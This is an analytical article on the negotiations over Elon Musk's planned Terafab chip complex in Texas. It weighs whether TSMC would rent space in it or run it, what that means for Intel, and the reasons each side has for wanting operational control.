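Shilov's headline of 3 October also said that Terafab would exclusively supply Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. The earliest firm source for this is Musk's description of the project at its launch in March. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla and SpaceX to build advanced chip facility Terafab in Austin* reported that Tesla would use one of his two planned chip designs, for cars and robots, and SpaceX would use the other, for data centres in orbit. If Terafab makes only those two designs, it will have no chips to sell to other companies.

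The list of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI probably began as a list of the companies behind the project. *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas* (Carlson and Grush, 2026) used it that way, and Intel named the same three when it joined. Since the owners were also the intended users, a reporter could list them as the companies Terafab would supply with little risk of misstating the plan.

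SpaceX's prospectus supports the plan but not the word "exclusively". SpaceX described the same two kinds of chip and said it wanted to relieve possible chip shortages "at SpaceX". 田 reasonably concluded that Terafab was meant to secure the group's own supply and was not a foundry taking outside orders. But that purpose does not rule out selling spare output later, and I have found no promise by Musk or SpaceX never to do so.

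SpaceX expects to keep buying many of its chips elsewhere, so it would be wrong to read "exclusively supply" as meaning that Musk's companies would buy chips only from Terafab.

### Filling a factory for one group

A foundry has many customers, so when phone makers cut their orders, it may be able to sell the capacity to a company that makes AI processors. Its customers also share the cost of developing each new process through the prices they pay. A factory that serves only its owners depends on their demand, and they bear the whole cost of idle machines.

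If SpaceX spent the $16.8 billion announced for the first phase and wrote it off evenly over five years, the fixed cost would be about $3.4 billion a year, whether the fab was full or half empty. Running at half capacity would therefore double the fixed cost per chip. In practice, buildings last longer than machines and the spending would be spread out, but the effect would be similar.

Most of the demand for Terafab's chips is supposed to come from AI satellites, which would have to be launched by rocket. In its June prospectus, SpaceX estimated that putting 100 gigawatts of these satellites into orbit each year would take thousands of launches and about a million tonnes of cargo. Its Starship rocket is designed to carry 100 tonnes, so that would mean 10,000 launches a year, or about 27 a day. A terawatt a year would need ten times as many. By the end of March 2026, SpaceX had put about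 7,400 tonnes into orbit in total. Later versions of Starship are meant to carry twice as much, and some of the chips would go to cars, robots and data centres on the ground. Still, if Starship is late, Terafab could be making many chips before there are rockets to launch them.

Terafab would begin with only two designs, and even a company with several product lines cannot always move production from one to another. Intel's PC business, for example, was shrinking in October, and Tan expected the slowdown to last at least until mid-2027, while Intel could not make enough server processors. Blackwood noted that the two markets created different capacity and inventory problems.

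Even if Terafab supplies only Musk's companies, some of the demand for its chips could come from outside them. SpaceX already rents computing power to Google, using 110,000 Nvidia processors, according to capefearadvisors. If SpaceX put Terafab's chips in its data centres and rented out their computing power, its customers would help pay for the fab without buying chips from it.

### Would a TSMC tenant break the rule?

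On 7 October Musk said TSMC might sublease part of the complex. Whether that is compatible with exclusive supply depends on what TSMC would make there and what "Terafab" refers to.

The claim that Terafab supplies only Musk's companies would hold if TSMC used its part of the site only for Tesla's and SpaceX's chips. If TSMC also made chips there for its other American customers, the claim would be false of the whole site's output but could still be true of the fabs that Musk's companies run. The narrower reading is favoured because SpaceX's prospectus defines Terafab as a manufacturing initiative rather than a piece of land, and a landlord does not normally count a tenant's products as its own.

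Rent from TSMC would help pay for the buildings and power plants, and TSMC's other customers could keep its part of the complex busy when Musk's companies needed fewer chips. The fabs that SpaceX kept for itself would depend on its own demand as much as before. SpaceX would also have less space for them, which would matter little in the first phase but might matter a lot if it tried to build all four.

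### Would TSMC push Intel out?

TSMC's entry could hurt Intel. TSMC would use its own process, so Intel's 14A might lose its place in Terafab, as Culpium argued in a report that 田 relayed. Engineers tune a fab's machines and methods to a particular process, so converting a finished fab to another company's process would be slow and expensive. The company that equips the first large fab therefore has an advantage when the owner orders the next.

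Intel would also lose bargaining power. As long as it was the only leading chipmaker willing to put its process into a fab that Musk owned, he had to accept its terms or try to develop a process himself. An offer from TSMC would give him an alternative from a company with a much better record of making chips for others. And Intel would miss the chance to show other potential customers that someone as demanding as Musk had trusted 14A.

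Having both TSMC and Intel on one site would also be difficult because they compete directly, and each would want to keep its methods secret from the other. Separate buildings and staff could partly solve this, but if SpaceX's engineers worked closely with both companies, each would worry about them passing its methods to the other.

The plan may be large enough for TSMC and Intel to do different work. SpaceX's applications to Texas describe four phases, with the later ones reaching their peak value between 2032 and 2037. TSMC could make chips in an early phase with a process it already runs, while Intel finished 14A for a later one. That would fit Musk's remark in April, which was about the state of 14A when Terafab scales up, not when it opens. Tesla already divides its AI5 chip between TSMC and Samsung, so Musk is used to working with rival chipmakers.

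Intel's announced role is also broader than 14A. It could package chips made by TSMC or help Tesla test new manufacturing methods at the research fab in Austin. Packaging would be a respectable business for Intel, but a shortage of materials would limit how much it could take on soon. 田 thought Musk might want to work with every chipmaker he can, building his own fab because TSMC could not make enough chips and still wanting TSMC as well if that was not enough.

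I find the second case more convincing for the complex as a whole, if SpaceX builds close to all four phases. But the first phase alone does pose a risk to Intel, because it may have room for only one main process, and TSMC's is ready. Intel could then remain a partner in Terafab, as Tan promised, but lose the work that would have mattered most to it.

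## 7 October: Musk says his companies will run the factory

Musk's reply of 3 October left open who would run the factory. On Wednesday 7 October, he said in another reply on X that his companies would run it.

### The exchange with Herbert Ong

The commentator Herbert Ong had suggested that TSMC would most likely own and operate the fab, while SpaceX invested in it or committed to buying its chips. Culpan's report had described a similar arrangement as the most likely. "No, we will build and run the fab," Musk answered, adding that there should be "ZERO doubt about that", according to webindia123's *Elon Musk rules out wider TSMC role in Texas Terafab* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI. "Maybe TSMC subleases part of the Terafab if they want," he wrote, "but nothing more than that."

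ANI had reported Musk's statement by 6:02 a.m. Texas time, so he posted it early that morning or the night before. Within a day or so, Tan told Bloomberg in Tokyo that Intel was staying in the project.

The news reports were generally right that Musk wanted his own companies to run the factory, but they were less careful about the talks. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 wrote in *马斯克排除台积电参与Terafab运营的可能性* that the two sides were considering only a sublease. Musk had written only what he would accept, so TSMC's negotiators could have been asking for much more, and Wei's remarks eight days later suggest that they were.

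ANI also got the order of events wrong, placing Musk's post after Wei had confirmed the talks. Like Times of Oman, it had probably mistaken Wei's April remarks for new ones. Musk was contradicting Ong, but ANI's version makes him seem to be contradicting Wei, who had not yet spoken publicly about the talks.

### What changed after 3 October

On 7 October, Musk limited TSMC's possible role inside Terafab to that of a tenant. His statement on 3 October could also have meant a TSMC fab with SpaceX as an investor, a joint venture, or a contract for TSMC to run the factory. He did not deny the talks or withdraw that statement, and a sublease would still count as the "something" he had mentioned.

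Musk may not have changed his mind. In January he said that Tesla needed to build and operate its own chip factory, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says Tesla Needs to Build Its Own Factory to Make Chips* (2026). At the launch in March he said that Tesla and SpaceX would run Terafab jointly, as Carlson and Grush reported. The October post repeats that position more forcefully, which suggests that he was correcting how others had read his first reply. It is also possible that TSMC had since asked for control and he was refusing publicly. Either way, the post is not binding, and he may be ruling out a compromise that he expects to make later.

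Musk's wording was ambiguous, though he sounded definite. He said that his companies would run "the fab" and that TSMC might sublease part of "the Terafab". If the fab and the Terafab are the same thing, TSMC would be renting space inside a factory that SpaceX operated. If Terafab is the whole complex, TSMC could have its own building and run it as it liked. The August plan to put everything "under one roof" supports the first reading, but a site of 100 million square feet has room for a separate TSMC building. A separate building would also be far more practical, because two rival chipmakers could hardly share a production line.

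"Sublease" is also a slightly odd word, because strictly only a tenant can sublease. Musk probably meant that SpaceX would rent out some of the site.

### Five forms a TSMC role could take

The table lists the usual terms of five possible arrangements. The last column shows how Musk's post applies to each if "the Terafab" means the whole complex.

| TSMC's role | Who pays | Who owns the tools | Who controls the process | Who gets the chips | Do Musk's words allow it? |
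|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant running its own fab on the site | SpaceX for the site and perhaps the building; TSMC for the tools and rent | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC's customers, perhaps including Musk's companies | Yes |
| Operator of a fab that Musk's companies own | Musk's companies, including a fee to TSMC | Musk's companies | TSMC | Musk's companies | No |
| Joint owner | Both sides, according to their stakes | The joint company | Normally TSMC, if it supplies the process | Whoever the contract names | No |
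| Licensor of a process | Musk's companies, including a licence fee | Musk's companies | Musk's staff, within the terms of TSMC's licence | Musk's companies | No, though they would still run the fab |
| Supplier from a separate fab | TSMC, perhaps with investment or a purchase guarantee from SpaceX | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC's customers, including Musk's companies | Yes, because the fab would be outside Terafab |

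**Tenant** is the only role inside Terafab that Musk explicitly allowed TSMC, and it would be a much bigger commitment than "subleases" suggests. A standard advanced fab costs about $25 billion, according to Lin, and the machines account for most of that, so TSMC would probably spend more on its part of the site than SpaceX did. SpaceX's announced $16.8 billion first-phase investment would not pay for even one such fab, so TSMC's spending might well come on top of it.

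TSMC would also need power and water from a site controlled by its landlord, SpaceX, which can still leave its agreement with the county at thirty days' notice. Vibration from construction next door could be another problem, since SpaceX plans to keep building new phases into the 2030s. Lin writes that the tolerance for vibration at 2 nanometres is effectively zero, because tiny movements can misalign the patterns on a wafer. A lease would have to deal with all of this before TSMC moved in any machines.

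Leasing space to TSMC could give Musk most of what Ong had described. TSMC would own its tools and run its fab, and it could sell the chips to SpaceX and Tesla. SpaceX would provide a building and collect rent instead of buying a stake. The main differences are that TSMC would occupy only part of the complex and Musk's companies would run the rest.

**Operator.** TSMC could run a fab owned by Musk's companies, as hotel chains often run buildings they don't own. TSMC would risk little of its own money. Musk's companies would pay for everything, but the factory's most important knowledge would belong to TSMC. Musk's post rules out this arrangement most directly, since he said that "we" would run the fab.

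TSMC could be a joint owner of the fab without operating it. A minority stake in a fab that SpaceX ran would fit the first part of Musk's post but not the words "nothing more than that". Culpan's second arrangement, in which Terafab holds the majority and TSMC supplies technology and experience, would also conflict with those words, even if SpaceX's staff were in charge.

A licence would suit Musk's wish for control better than the other arrangements, because his staff would run a process that another company had already made to work. But taken literally, "nothing more than that" rules out a licence from TSMC, which does not license its processes anyway. Musk put no such limit on Intel, which does license its processes, so his post is compatible with running Terafab on an Intel process.

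**Supplier.** TSMC already makes chips for Musk's companies, and his post does not suggest that he wants it to stop. It is unclear whether TSMC would build something new to supply them. Stan (2026) had reported on 1 October, in *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips*, that TSMC was considering its own campus in Texas, where each fab would cost at least $20 billion. If TSMC built that campus away from Grimes County, SpaceX could invest in it and reserve part of its output while still building and running Terafab. Ong's suggestion would then be right about a TSMC fab in Texas but not about Terafab.

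TSMC could also combine two of these roles by supplying Musk from Arizona or a Texas campus first and renting space at Terafab later. Because each fab costs so much, TSMC would need a reason to put one on Musk's land instead of its own. A site with power and tax agreements might save it time. TSMC would welcome a large customer next door but doesn't need one, because chips are cheap to ship.

### Why Musk wants to run it himself

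Musk gave no reasons in the post, but he had given several earlier in the year, most often citing chip supply. He told analysts on 28 January that Tesla would have to build a very large fab "in order to remove the probable constraint in three or four years," Bloomberg Law reported.

That is a good reason to want more factories, but a weaker reason to insist on running them. Three or four years from January 2026 is 2029 or early 2030, when SpaceX's tax forecast shows the first phase only just reaching its full value. The fab would probably reach commercial output sooner with TSMC's engineers in charge. Musk had also said in April that he would not need Terafab if TSMC could make enough chips, and a TSMC-run fab that reserved its output for him would partly meet that condition.

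Control would still help Musk with supply in one respect, because a purchase contract can reserve an existing fab's output but does not let the customer decide when to build another. TSMC has been cautious about expanding because demand could fall. If Musk ran Terafab, he could add capacity as soon as he could pay for it, but SpaceX and Tesla would bear the loss if demand fell short.

Musk also wants to make more kinds of chip than TSMC does. In January he described "a very big fab that includes logic, memory and packaging, domestically". Lin reports that he thinks memory could hold back AI more than processors do. TSMC makes processors and packages them with memory, but it gets the memory chips from other companies. It could not run all of Terafab as Musk imagines it, and someone would have to coordinate the stages. This is a reason for Musk's companies to control the complex, but not necessarily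 to run the processor fab, which is the hardest part and the one TSMC knows best. They don't need to run it to make the chips domestically either, since TSMC would also be making them in Texas.

Having every stage on one site could speed up design. If a test chip failed, the designers could in principle change it and run another batch without waiting for a place in a foundry's schedule. It is unclear how much time this would save, because each new wafer would still have to go through the whole process. Tesla's planned research fab could provide this benefit by itself.

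Musk's larger reason seems to be that he doesn't trust the industry's idea of what is possible, so he doesn't want to hand his factory to TSMC, which set the industry's habits. At the launch he called Terafab "the most epic chip-building exercise in history by far" and promised to change the scale of the discussion "by a few orders of magnitude", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Terafab Fever Dream Exposes Reality of the AI Chip Crunch* (2026).

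### Cheeseburgers in the cleanroom

Musk's most specific complaint is about cleanrooms. "I think they are getting clean rooms wrong in these modern fabs," he said in a Moonshots podcast interview that Lin quoted in March. He said fabs needed a different design, and bet that Tesla would have a 2-nanometre fab where he could eat a cheeseburger and smoke a cigar.

A cleanroom is the hall where the machines stand. Fans constantly push filtered air through it, and the staff wear suits that cover their hair and skin, because a particle far too small to see can ruin a chip. The gases fed into the machines have to be just as clean. Lin writes that suppliers must limit contaminants in them to parts per billion.

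The bet has some technical basis. In a modern fab, wafers travel between machines in sealed pods, and robots unload them inside small enclosures with their own filtered air. If the pods and enclosures never leaked, the air in the rest of the hall would hardly matter. A chipmaker could then build a simpler hall and spend less on moving and filtering air.

But seals leak, and engineers have to open the machines to repair them. The clean hall protects the wafers when other safeguards fail. Cigar smoke would be especially risky because it contains vapours as well as particles. One of these vapours, ammonia, can spoil the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print patterns on the wafer. The possible saving is also limited, since most of the money goes on machines. A small loss of yield on 2-nanometre wafers could easily cost more than the simpler hall saved.

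Musk may have been exaggerating for a podcast audience, and he was talking about Tesla before anyone had named Grimes County. Still, of the reasons he has given, this one most clearly requires his companies to run the factory. A foundry running Terafab would copy the methods of its existing fabs, because it knows what yields they produce, and would have no reason to risk its wafers on Musk's theory of cleanrooms. After Wei's earnings call, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* joked that TSMC's management would automatically exclude burgers and cigars.

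Musk could experiment cheaply at Tesla's research fab first. A few thousand wafers a month would be enough to show whether yields suffered, and a failure there would not leave his companies short of chips.

### The objection from inexperience

The main objection to Musk's plan is that his companies have never run an advanced fab. Tesla has designed chips for its cars and its Dojo supercomputer, but it has paid TSMC and Samsung to make them. After Musk raised the idea, Tom's Hardware reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had warned that building such an operation would be extremely hard. Huang isn't neutral, because he sells processors to Musk's companies and depends on TSMC to make them, but he also knows better than most what a TSMC customer would have to replace to make its own chips. AMD and IBM once made their own processors but gave up their fabs despite decades of experience.

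Musk could more easily hire companies to build the factory than to run it. TSMC itself uses contractors. Lin names two Taiwanese firms, United Integrated Services and Marketech, that lead construction at its Arizona site, planning the factory and connecting the machines to gas, water and power. SpaceX could hire firms like these, but it could not hire TSMC's network of about 3,000 suppliers as a group. It would also have to wait its turn for ASML's machines, and Lin notes that Tesla has no established priority there over Intel, TSMC and Samsung.

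The factory's planned size makes the problem worse. Lin says the industry calls a site a "gigafab" when it can start more than 100,000 wafers a month. Musk's goal of a million a month would equal ten gigafabs, and the company that would run them has not yet run one. Lin thought reaching that goal could cost about a trillion dollars over a decade, more than eight times the maximum SpaceX has said it might spend in Grimes County.

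A veteran analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) said on 14 October that the project would take five to ten years to materialise, which would mean 2031 to 2036. The low end of that estimate matches the high end of Wei's rule of three to five years. The longer timeline seems reasonable for a newcomer.

Musk usually answers that he has no other way to get enough chips, as he did in a March speech that index.vn reported, citing Bloomberg. This explains why he would try something very difficult, but it doesn't show that he would succeed. It is also less persuasive once TSMC is willing to discuss building in Texas.

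His companies' hiring is a better answer. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported that Terafab planned to recruit engineers from Taiwan, according to Zuhair at the technology site Wccftech. In June, Tesla hired Gary Jiang from Intel. A company with no experience can hire very experienced people, and Musk can offer them high pay and the chance to design a fab from scratch.

That only partly answers the objection. Experienced engineers know what usually goes wrong and how to look for it, but they cannot lawfully bring their former employer's recipes or defect records, and a team drawn from several companies has to agree on one way of working. A licence from Intel could fill some of the gap. Tesla's research fab would let the new team practise before SpaceX fills a much larger building with machines.

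All this makes it plausible that Musk's companies could learn to run an advanced fab, but it gives little reason to expect them to do so by 2029, or to match TSMC's yields soon afterwards. Under a sublease, TSMC could agree to sell Musk chips from its own fab on the site for part of the time his staff were learning to run theirs. His staff would learn very little from TSMC, though, because it would keep them out of its building.

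## 15 October: TSMC confirms the talks and sets a condition

Wei spoke about Terafab on Thursday 15 October, during TSMC's third-quarter earnings call and eight days after Musk's post. He does not seem to have planned an announcement. In the transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*, an article on 华尔街见闻, Texas and Terafab come up only after the prepared remarks, once analysts begin asking questions. Wei must have expected the subjects to come up, but he was improvising in English, and reporters' versions of his answer differ.

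### What Wei said

Wei treated TSMC's own expansion as separate from Terafab. He said most of TSMC's large customers are American and were asking for more capacity in the United States. TSMC had therefore started to look beyond Arizona, where it has pledged $265 billion. "We sent the teams to Texas to do all the evaluation," he said, according to ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk gave help from the US government as another reason and noted that TSMC had not yet formally decided to invest (黃, 2026, *台積電法說》合作Terafab有譜？*).

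Wei said TSMC was talking to "one of our customers who is trying to build a fab, Terafab", and was checking whether it could use that capacity (Duprey, 2026, *Taiwan Semiconductor Wants In on SpaceX's Terafab*). The talks were continuing. Zhang reported Wei as saying that TSMC would share any "solid conclusion" they produced.

Wei did not say which customer he meant. Duprey took him to mean SpaceX. That is likely, since SpaceX holds the land, but Tesla is also a TSMC customer.

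Readers of the news reports could easily confuse TSMC's own possible campus with Terafab. ABC News reported that the condition applied to "a plant in Texas", which might mean either project.

张's summary also said that TSMC was looking at Terafab's "idle" capacity. Wei's answer, as quoted in the same article, does not include the word "idle", and Terafab has not been built yet, so it has no machines to sit idle. In the chip industry, capacity normally means the number of wafers a fab can process in a month. Wei may have used "capacity" more loosely to mean the space and power Terafab would have, since he went on to say that TSMC would have to run the fab itself.

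### What the analyst asked

An analyst then pressed Wei on the form of the arrangement. The published accounts differ on the exact question.

| Source | What the analyst asked | How Wei answered |
|---|---|---|
| Duprey | Would TSMC own the facility? | The two sides were still discussing it, and "either way it would be possible" |
| Zhang | Would TSMC operate any facility that came out of the talks? | "It's not either way, it would be possible", and then the condition |
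| 张 | Would TSMC own and operate these fabs? | Various forms of cooperation were possible, but TSMC had to operate the fab |
| 黃 | Might the companies form a joint venture or work together in some other way? | Every form was open to discussion, but TSMC had to operate the fab |

The condition, in Zhang's wording, was that "the fab has to be run by TSMC".

Zhang's version of the question can't be complete, because Wei would hardly have said that TSMC might or might not operate the fab and then immediately that it had to. His answer makes sense if the analyst asked about ownership, or about both ownership and operation, because "either way" then refers to who owns the fab. "It's not either way" was probably a false start that Wei dropped before going on with "either way, it would be possible".

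Wei insisted that TSMC's people run production but left ownership open. SpaceX could own the building, own the machines as well, or share a company with TSMC. That is more flexible than some headlines suggested. Chen's headline called control of the fab "non-negotiable", which is a fair reading of "has to", but the talks were still going on, and negotiators sometimes give up conditions they have announced.

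### Why a foundry wants to run the fab

Wei gave no reason for the condition. A Korean news report, 박 (2026), *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기*, linked it to an industry fear that Musk's engineers would absorb a partner's know-how and that a customer might become a competitor. 박 noted that Wei had not mentioned this fear himself, so the explanation is an inference, though an easy one to draw.

A process is partly stored in the machines as recipes, which include temperatures, gas flows, timings, and the small corrections that engineers have made after thousands of failures. Whoever runs the machines can see the recipes. A contract could forbid Musk's staff to use the recipes elsewhere, but they would still remember what they had learned, and their employer intended to run other fabs on the same site.

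TSMC also protects its customers' designs. To print a chip, it needs the customer's masks, the patterned plates that carry the design of each layer. If TSMC made chips at Terafab for other American companies while SpaceX's staff ran the building, those staff could learn how many chips a rival had ordered, when it would get them and how well they worked. Some of these customers compete with Musk's companies in AI. In his prepared remarks, Wei listed customers' trust among the things that would let TSMC profit from the demand for AI chips. The risk to customers would largely disappear if TSMC used its part of Terafab only for SpaceX and Tesla, but TSMC would still need to protect the recipes.

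Yield is another reason. If a wafer holds 60 large processors, a yield of 80 percent gives 48 working chips. A yield of 50 percent gives only 30, and each one costs 60 percent more to make. The early months of a process are expensive even for TSMC. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter, mainly because of the 2-nanometre ramp. That process brought in only 8 percent of wafer revenue, and TSMC was ramping it at home in Taiwan. TSMC would be taking a large risk if it let a team that had never run an advanced fab manage a ramp in Texas.

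Musk had made this risk more concrete on 10 October, when he spoke by video to a gathering of Tesla fans in Austin. He said he had visited the fabs of TSMC, Samsung and others and found that they did not use custom machines, whereas Tesla was very good at building its own manufacturing equipment. Terafab would start with standard machines, he said, then modify them to process more wafers, and build new ones wherever production got stuck.

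Musk may be right that chipmakers are too conservative, but engineers who change a machine have to show that the chips still work afterwards. TSMC also gains a lot from keeping its machines alike. It is converting 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan to make 3-nanometre chips, and it moves production between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines as orders change. This would be harder if each fab had its own modified machines. It is hard to imagine a factory where Musk's engineers could experiment freely and TSMC could still guarantee the yield, which is probably the best reason to take both men seriously when each insists on running it.

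Finally, TSMC has to deliver on time, because a company that has planned a product around its wafers will blame TSMC if they are late, whoever employs the factory's workers. Wei told analysts on the same call that getting customers' products to market was TSMC's top priority. The operator also decides which customers' wafers get priority, and TSMC guards that decision closely. According to 三立新聞網's *台積電、馬斯克Terafab「談新廠合作」？* (2026), Wei repeated on 15 October that customers may not resell or auction their wafer allocations.

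Some of these reasons don't require TSMC to run all of Terafab. It could protect its recipes, yield and delivery dates in a separate building with its own staff, even if Musk's companies ran everything else.

### Dresden and Kumamoto

TSMC has shared fabs with customers before. In August 2023 it announced the European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, a joint venture in Dresden. TSMC said it would own 70 percent and operate the fab, while Bosch, Infineon and NXP would each own 10 percent. It runs its fab in Kumamoto, Japan, through JASM. Under the ownership plan it announced in February 2024, TSMC would hold about 86.5 percent of JASM, Sony's chip division 6 percent, the car-parts maker Denso 5.5 percent and Toyota 2 percent.

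| Joint venture | TSMC's share | Partners' combined share | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden | 70% | 30% | TSMC |
| Kumamoto | About 86.5% | About 13.5% | TSMC, through JASM |

TSMC's first Kumamoto fab was in volume production by October 2025, when its Dresden fab was still under construction, according to The Motley Fool's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Both began as projects for older kinds of chip. But Wei said in his prepared remarks in October 2026 that TSMC planned to make 3-nanometre chips in the second Kumamoto fab from 2028, so it will evidently bring an advanced process into a joint venture it controls.

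The two ventures support what Wei said about operating fabs. In both, TSMC sold shares to customers but ran the fab itself. Bosch and Infineon have their own fabs in Dresden, yet they still left the joint fab there to TSMC. A Texas site where SpaceX ran some fabs and TSMC ran another would be fairly similar.

They are much weaker precedents for "either way". In both cases TSMC owns a large majority, so it can appoint the managers and hardly needs a separate right to operate. If SpaceX owned the fab, TSMC's control would rest on a contract with SpaceX, and Musk wanted to run the fab himself. TSMC has accepted a minority share before, holding about 39 percent of SSMC, its Singapore venture with NXP, but that fab made far older chips. A leading-edge fab that TSMC ran and a customer owned would be new.

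### Musk and Wei side by side

Duprey wrote that Wei's demand directly contradicted Musk. On most points, though, the two men agreed or were talking about different things.

| | Musk, 3 and 7 October | Wei, 15 October | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there talks? | Yes, "just discussions" | Yes, and they are continuing | No |
| Who builds? | "We will build" the fab | A customer "is trying to build" it | No |
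| Who operates? | Musk's companies | TSMC | Only if they mean the same fab |
| What space would TSMC use? | Perhaps part of Terafab, under a sublease | TSMC is checking whether it can use the capacity; no amount given | Not necessarily |
| What is agreed? | Nothing yet, though "something may come of it" | Nothing yet; TSMC will report any conclusion | No |

Musk had said "build and run" as if the two went together, but Wei contested only the "run" part and said nothing about construction. He seemed content for Musk's companies to put up the building, and TSMC hires contractors for much of that work anyway.

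Whether Musk and Wei disagree about who would operate the factory depends on what each meant by "the fab". Musk was rejecting Ong's suggestion that TSMC would own and operate Terafab, so he meant the main factory, and he made an exception for a part that TSMC might sublease. Wei had just described Terafab as "a fab" that a customer was trying to build. If he meant all of Terafab when he next said "the fab", their positions are incompatible and one of them will have to give way.

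Both statements can be true if Wei meant only the fab that TSMC would use. Musk's companies would then build the complex and run most of it, while TSMC would rent and run part of it. Of the five forms of partnership that Musk's post raised, renting space is the only one inside Terafab that fits what both men said. TSMC could also supply Musk from its own fab elsewhere, but then it would not be using Terafab's capacity.

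Wei's published answers somewhat favour this second reading. He said that TSMC was looking into using Terafab's capacity, as a tenant would, and did not ask to take over the factory. Tom's Hardware likewise described negotiations about the use of Terafab. Musk also wants Terafab to make memory, which TSMC does not make, and it would be strange for Wei to demand control of a memory factory in passing. In 张's account, the analyst asked about "these fabs" in the plural, so Wei's reply sounds more like a general rule for any fab TSMC takes part in. However, Wei never mentioned a lease or limited his condition to part of the site, and "the fab", read literally, most naturally refers to the one he had just named.

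Even the second reading could leave room for dispute. The first phase may have space for only one large processor fab. If TSMC rented and ran that fab, Musk could still say that his companies ran Terafab, but they would be running the packaging, the memory and some later phases while TSMC did the most important work. If TSMC took a small building at the edge of the site, Musk would have kept nearly everything he asked for on 7 October. Both arrangements would count as a sublease, so the size of TSMC's part and when it opened would matter more than whether it was called one.

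### TSMC's bargaining position

Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reported for DIGITIMES that supply-chain sources thought Wei was using the earnings call to show his strength. They considered the record profit less important than TSMC's increasingly open assertion of the bargaining power it had gained from its lead in process technology and its manufacturing scale. Chen's headline included Terafab among the examples.

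Much of what TSMC reported suggests that it can do without SpaceX's money, though it would welcome the offer. Wei said that demand was "still far above our capability today to supply", so TSMC can sell its advanced wafers to other customers if Musk walks away. It had about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. It spent $13.8 billion on capital investment in the third quarter, and at that rate the $16.8 billion announced for Terafab's first phase would cover less than four months of its capital spending.

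TSMC also has other places to build. 自由時報's *台積電德州新廠傳砸3.8兆？* (2026) relayed American press reports that the Dallas area was a possible site, with room for six advanced fabs. The NT$3.8 trillion in the headline is six fabs at $20 billion each, converted into Taiwan dollars. TSMC had not announced a budget or a site, and its tax application in Texas came later. Even an unconfirmed alternative helps TSMC negotiate, because Musk can't assume that it needs Grimes County to build in Texas.

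The threat of Terafab as a competitor also doesn't seem to put much pressure on Wei. The veteran analyst quoted by Focus Taiwan the day before the call expected Terafab to have no effect on TSMC in the short to medium term. TSMC expects to have moved to a newer process by the time Musk's companies could run an advanced fab well. It plans volume production of A14, its 1.4-nanometre rival to Intel's 14A, in 2028. Wei said that more customers were helping to develop A14 than had helped with the 2-nanometre process at the same stage.

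### What Musk has to offer

Musk's main advantage is demand. SpaceX put $15.83 billion into AI computing in the second quarter, according to Duprey, nearly as much as the planned investment in Terafab's first phase. A purchase guarantee from a customer of that size would be valuable if the AI boom slowed, though Wei did not seem to expect that. He called the AI market very strong and said TSMC remained confident in it. He was cautious about 2027 because higher component prices and an uncertain economy were hurting consumer and other price-sensitive products.

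SpaceX also has land, permits and tax agreements, and it might pay for a building. Fabs outside Taiwan cost TSMC more to run. Huang, its chief financial officer, expected their early production to take nearly 2 percentage points off its gross margin in 2026 and 3 to 4 points in later years. On the third quarter's revenue of about $46.7 billion, 3 to 4 points would be $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion. If SpaceX paid for the building and charged TSMC a low rent, that could reduce the cost somewhat. Duprey argued that running the fab would protect TSMC's margins, but as long as TSMC keeps the yield high, its margins probably depend more on who pays for the fab.

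It is less clear how much time the site would save. TSMC plans to build 13 plants in Taiwan and another five or six abroad over the next few years, and Huang said manufacturing equipment was in short supply. A finished building in Grimes County would not help much if TSMC had to wait for the machines or had no experienced engineers to spare.

Musk could take his orders elsewhere. Intel is still part of Terafab, and Samsung already has a large contract with Tesla. The Terafab team had also asked Samsung for support, according to an April Bloomberg report that 박 cited. Wei seems to care about losing business to rivals. "We have no intention to leave food on the table for others," he said on the call. He was talking about TSMC's general efforts to add capacity, but an order big enough to make Intel's 14A a success would be a lot of business to lose.

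Musk needs chips soon. He told investors on SpaceX's second-quarter call that Nvidia would give the company only "a very small percentage of their GPUs next year". Whoever runs Terafab, it would not produce much before 2029, even on a quick schedule. TSMC could supply wafers sooner from its existing fabs, and Musk might accept its terms in Texas in return. But Wei would have to find those wafers without breaking his promise not to favour any customer.

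## Late October to December: a reported shift and TSMC's Texas application

By 2 November, less than three weeks after Wei's earnings call, news sites were relaying a new report from DIGITIMES, the Taiwanese trade publication for which Chen had covered the call. According to the report, Musk was rethinking his plan to run Terafab himself, and TSMC might build the factory as well as operate it.

### What DIGITIMES reported

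Seyfferth's German article *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen* (2026) reported early that Monday that Musk was backing away from his hard line. Two Chinese accounts gave more detail the next day. The technology news site 凤凰网科技 credited DIGITIMES and its supply-chain sources in *马斯克拟与台积电重谈Terafab合作，运营权成谈判焦点* (2026). 东方财富网 carried a version from Cailian Press that cited supply-chain sources without naming DIGITIMES. The two Chinese accounts share so many details that they probably have a single origin.

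The Chinese accounts differ on how definite the shift was. 凤凰网科技 wrote that Musk was reassessing the project and might reopen negotiations, while Cailian Press wrote that his position had softened and that the two sides were preparing to negotiate again. Both accounts suggest that the talks had stopped, but on 15 October Wei had described them as continuing. More likely, the two sides had kept talking and were now discussing different terms.

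The accounts agree that TSMC might take main responsibility for building and running the fab, and that the ownership and investment shares remained undecided. The discussions also covered advanced packaging, which was still scarce.

If this is right, Musk was considering giving up more than Wei had publicly asked for. Wei wanted TSMC to run the fab but seemed content for a customer to build it. If TSMC also led the construction, the arrangement would be close to the one Herbert Ong had suggested, which Musk had rejected with "ZERO doubt". But building and running a fab are hard to separate, because an operator wants the pipes, power supply and machine layout to match its other fabs. TSMC would probably have to design any fab it ran.

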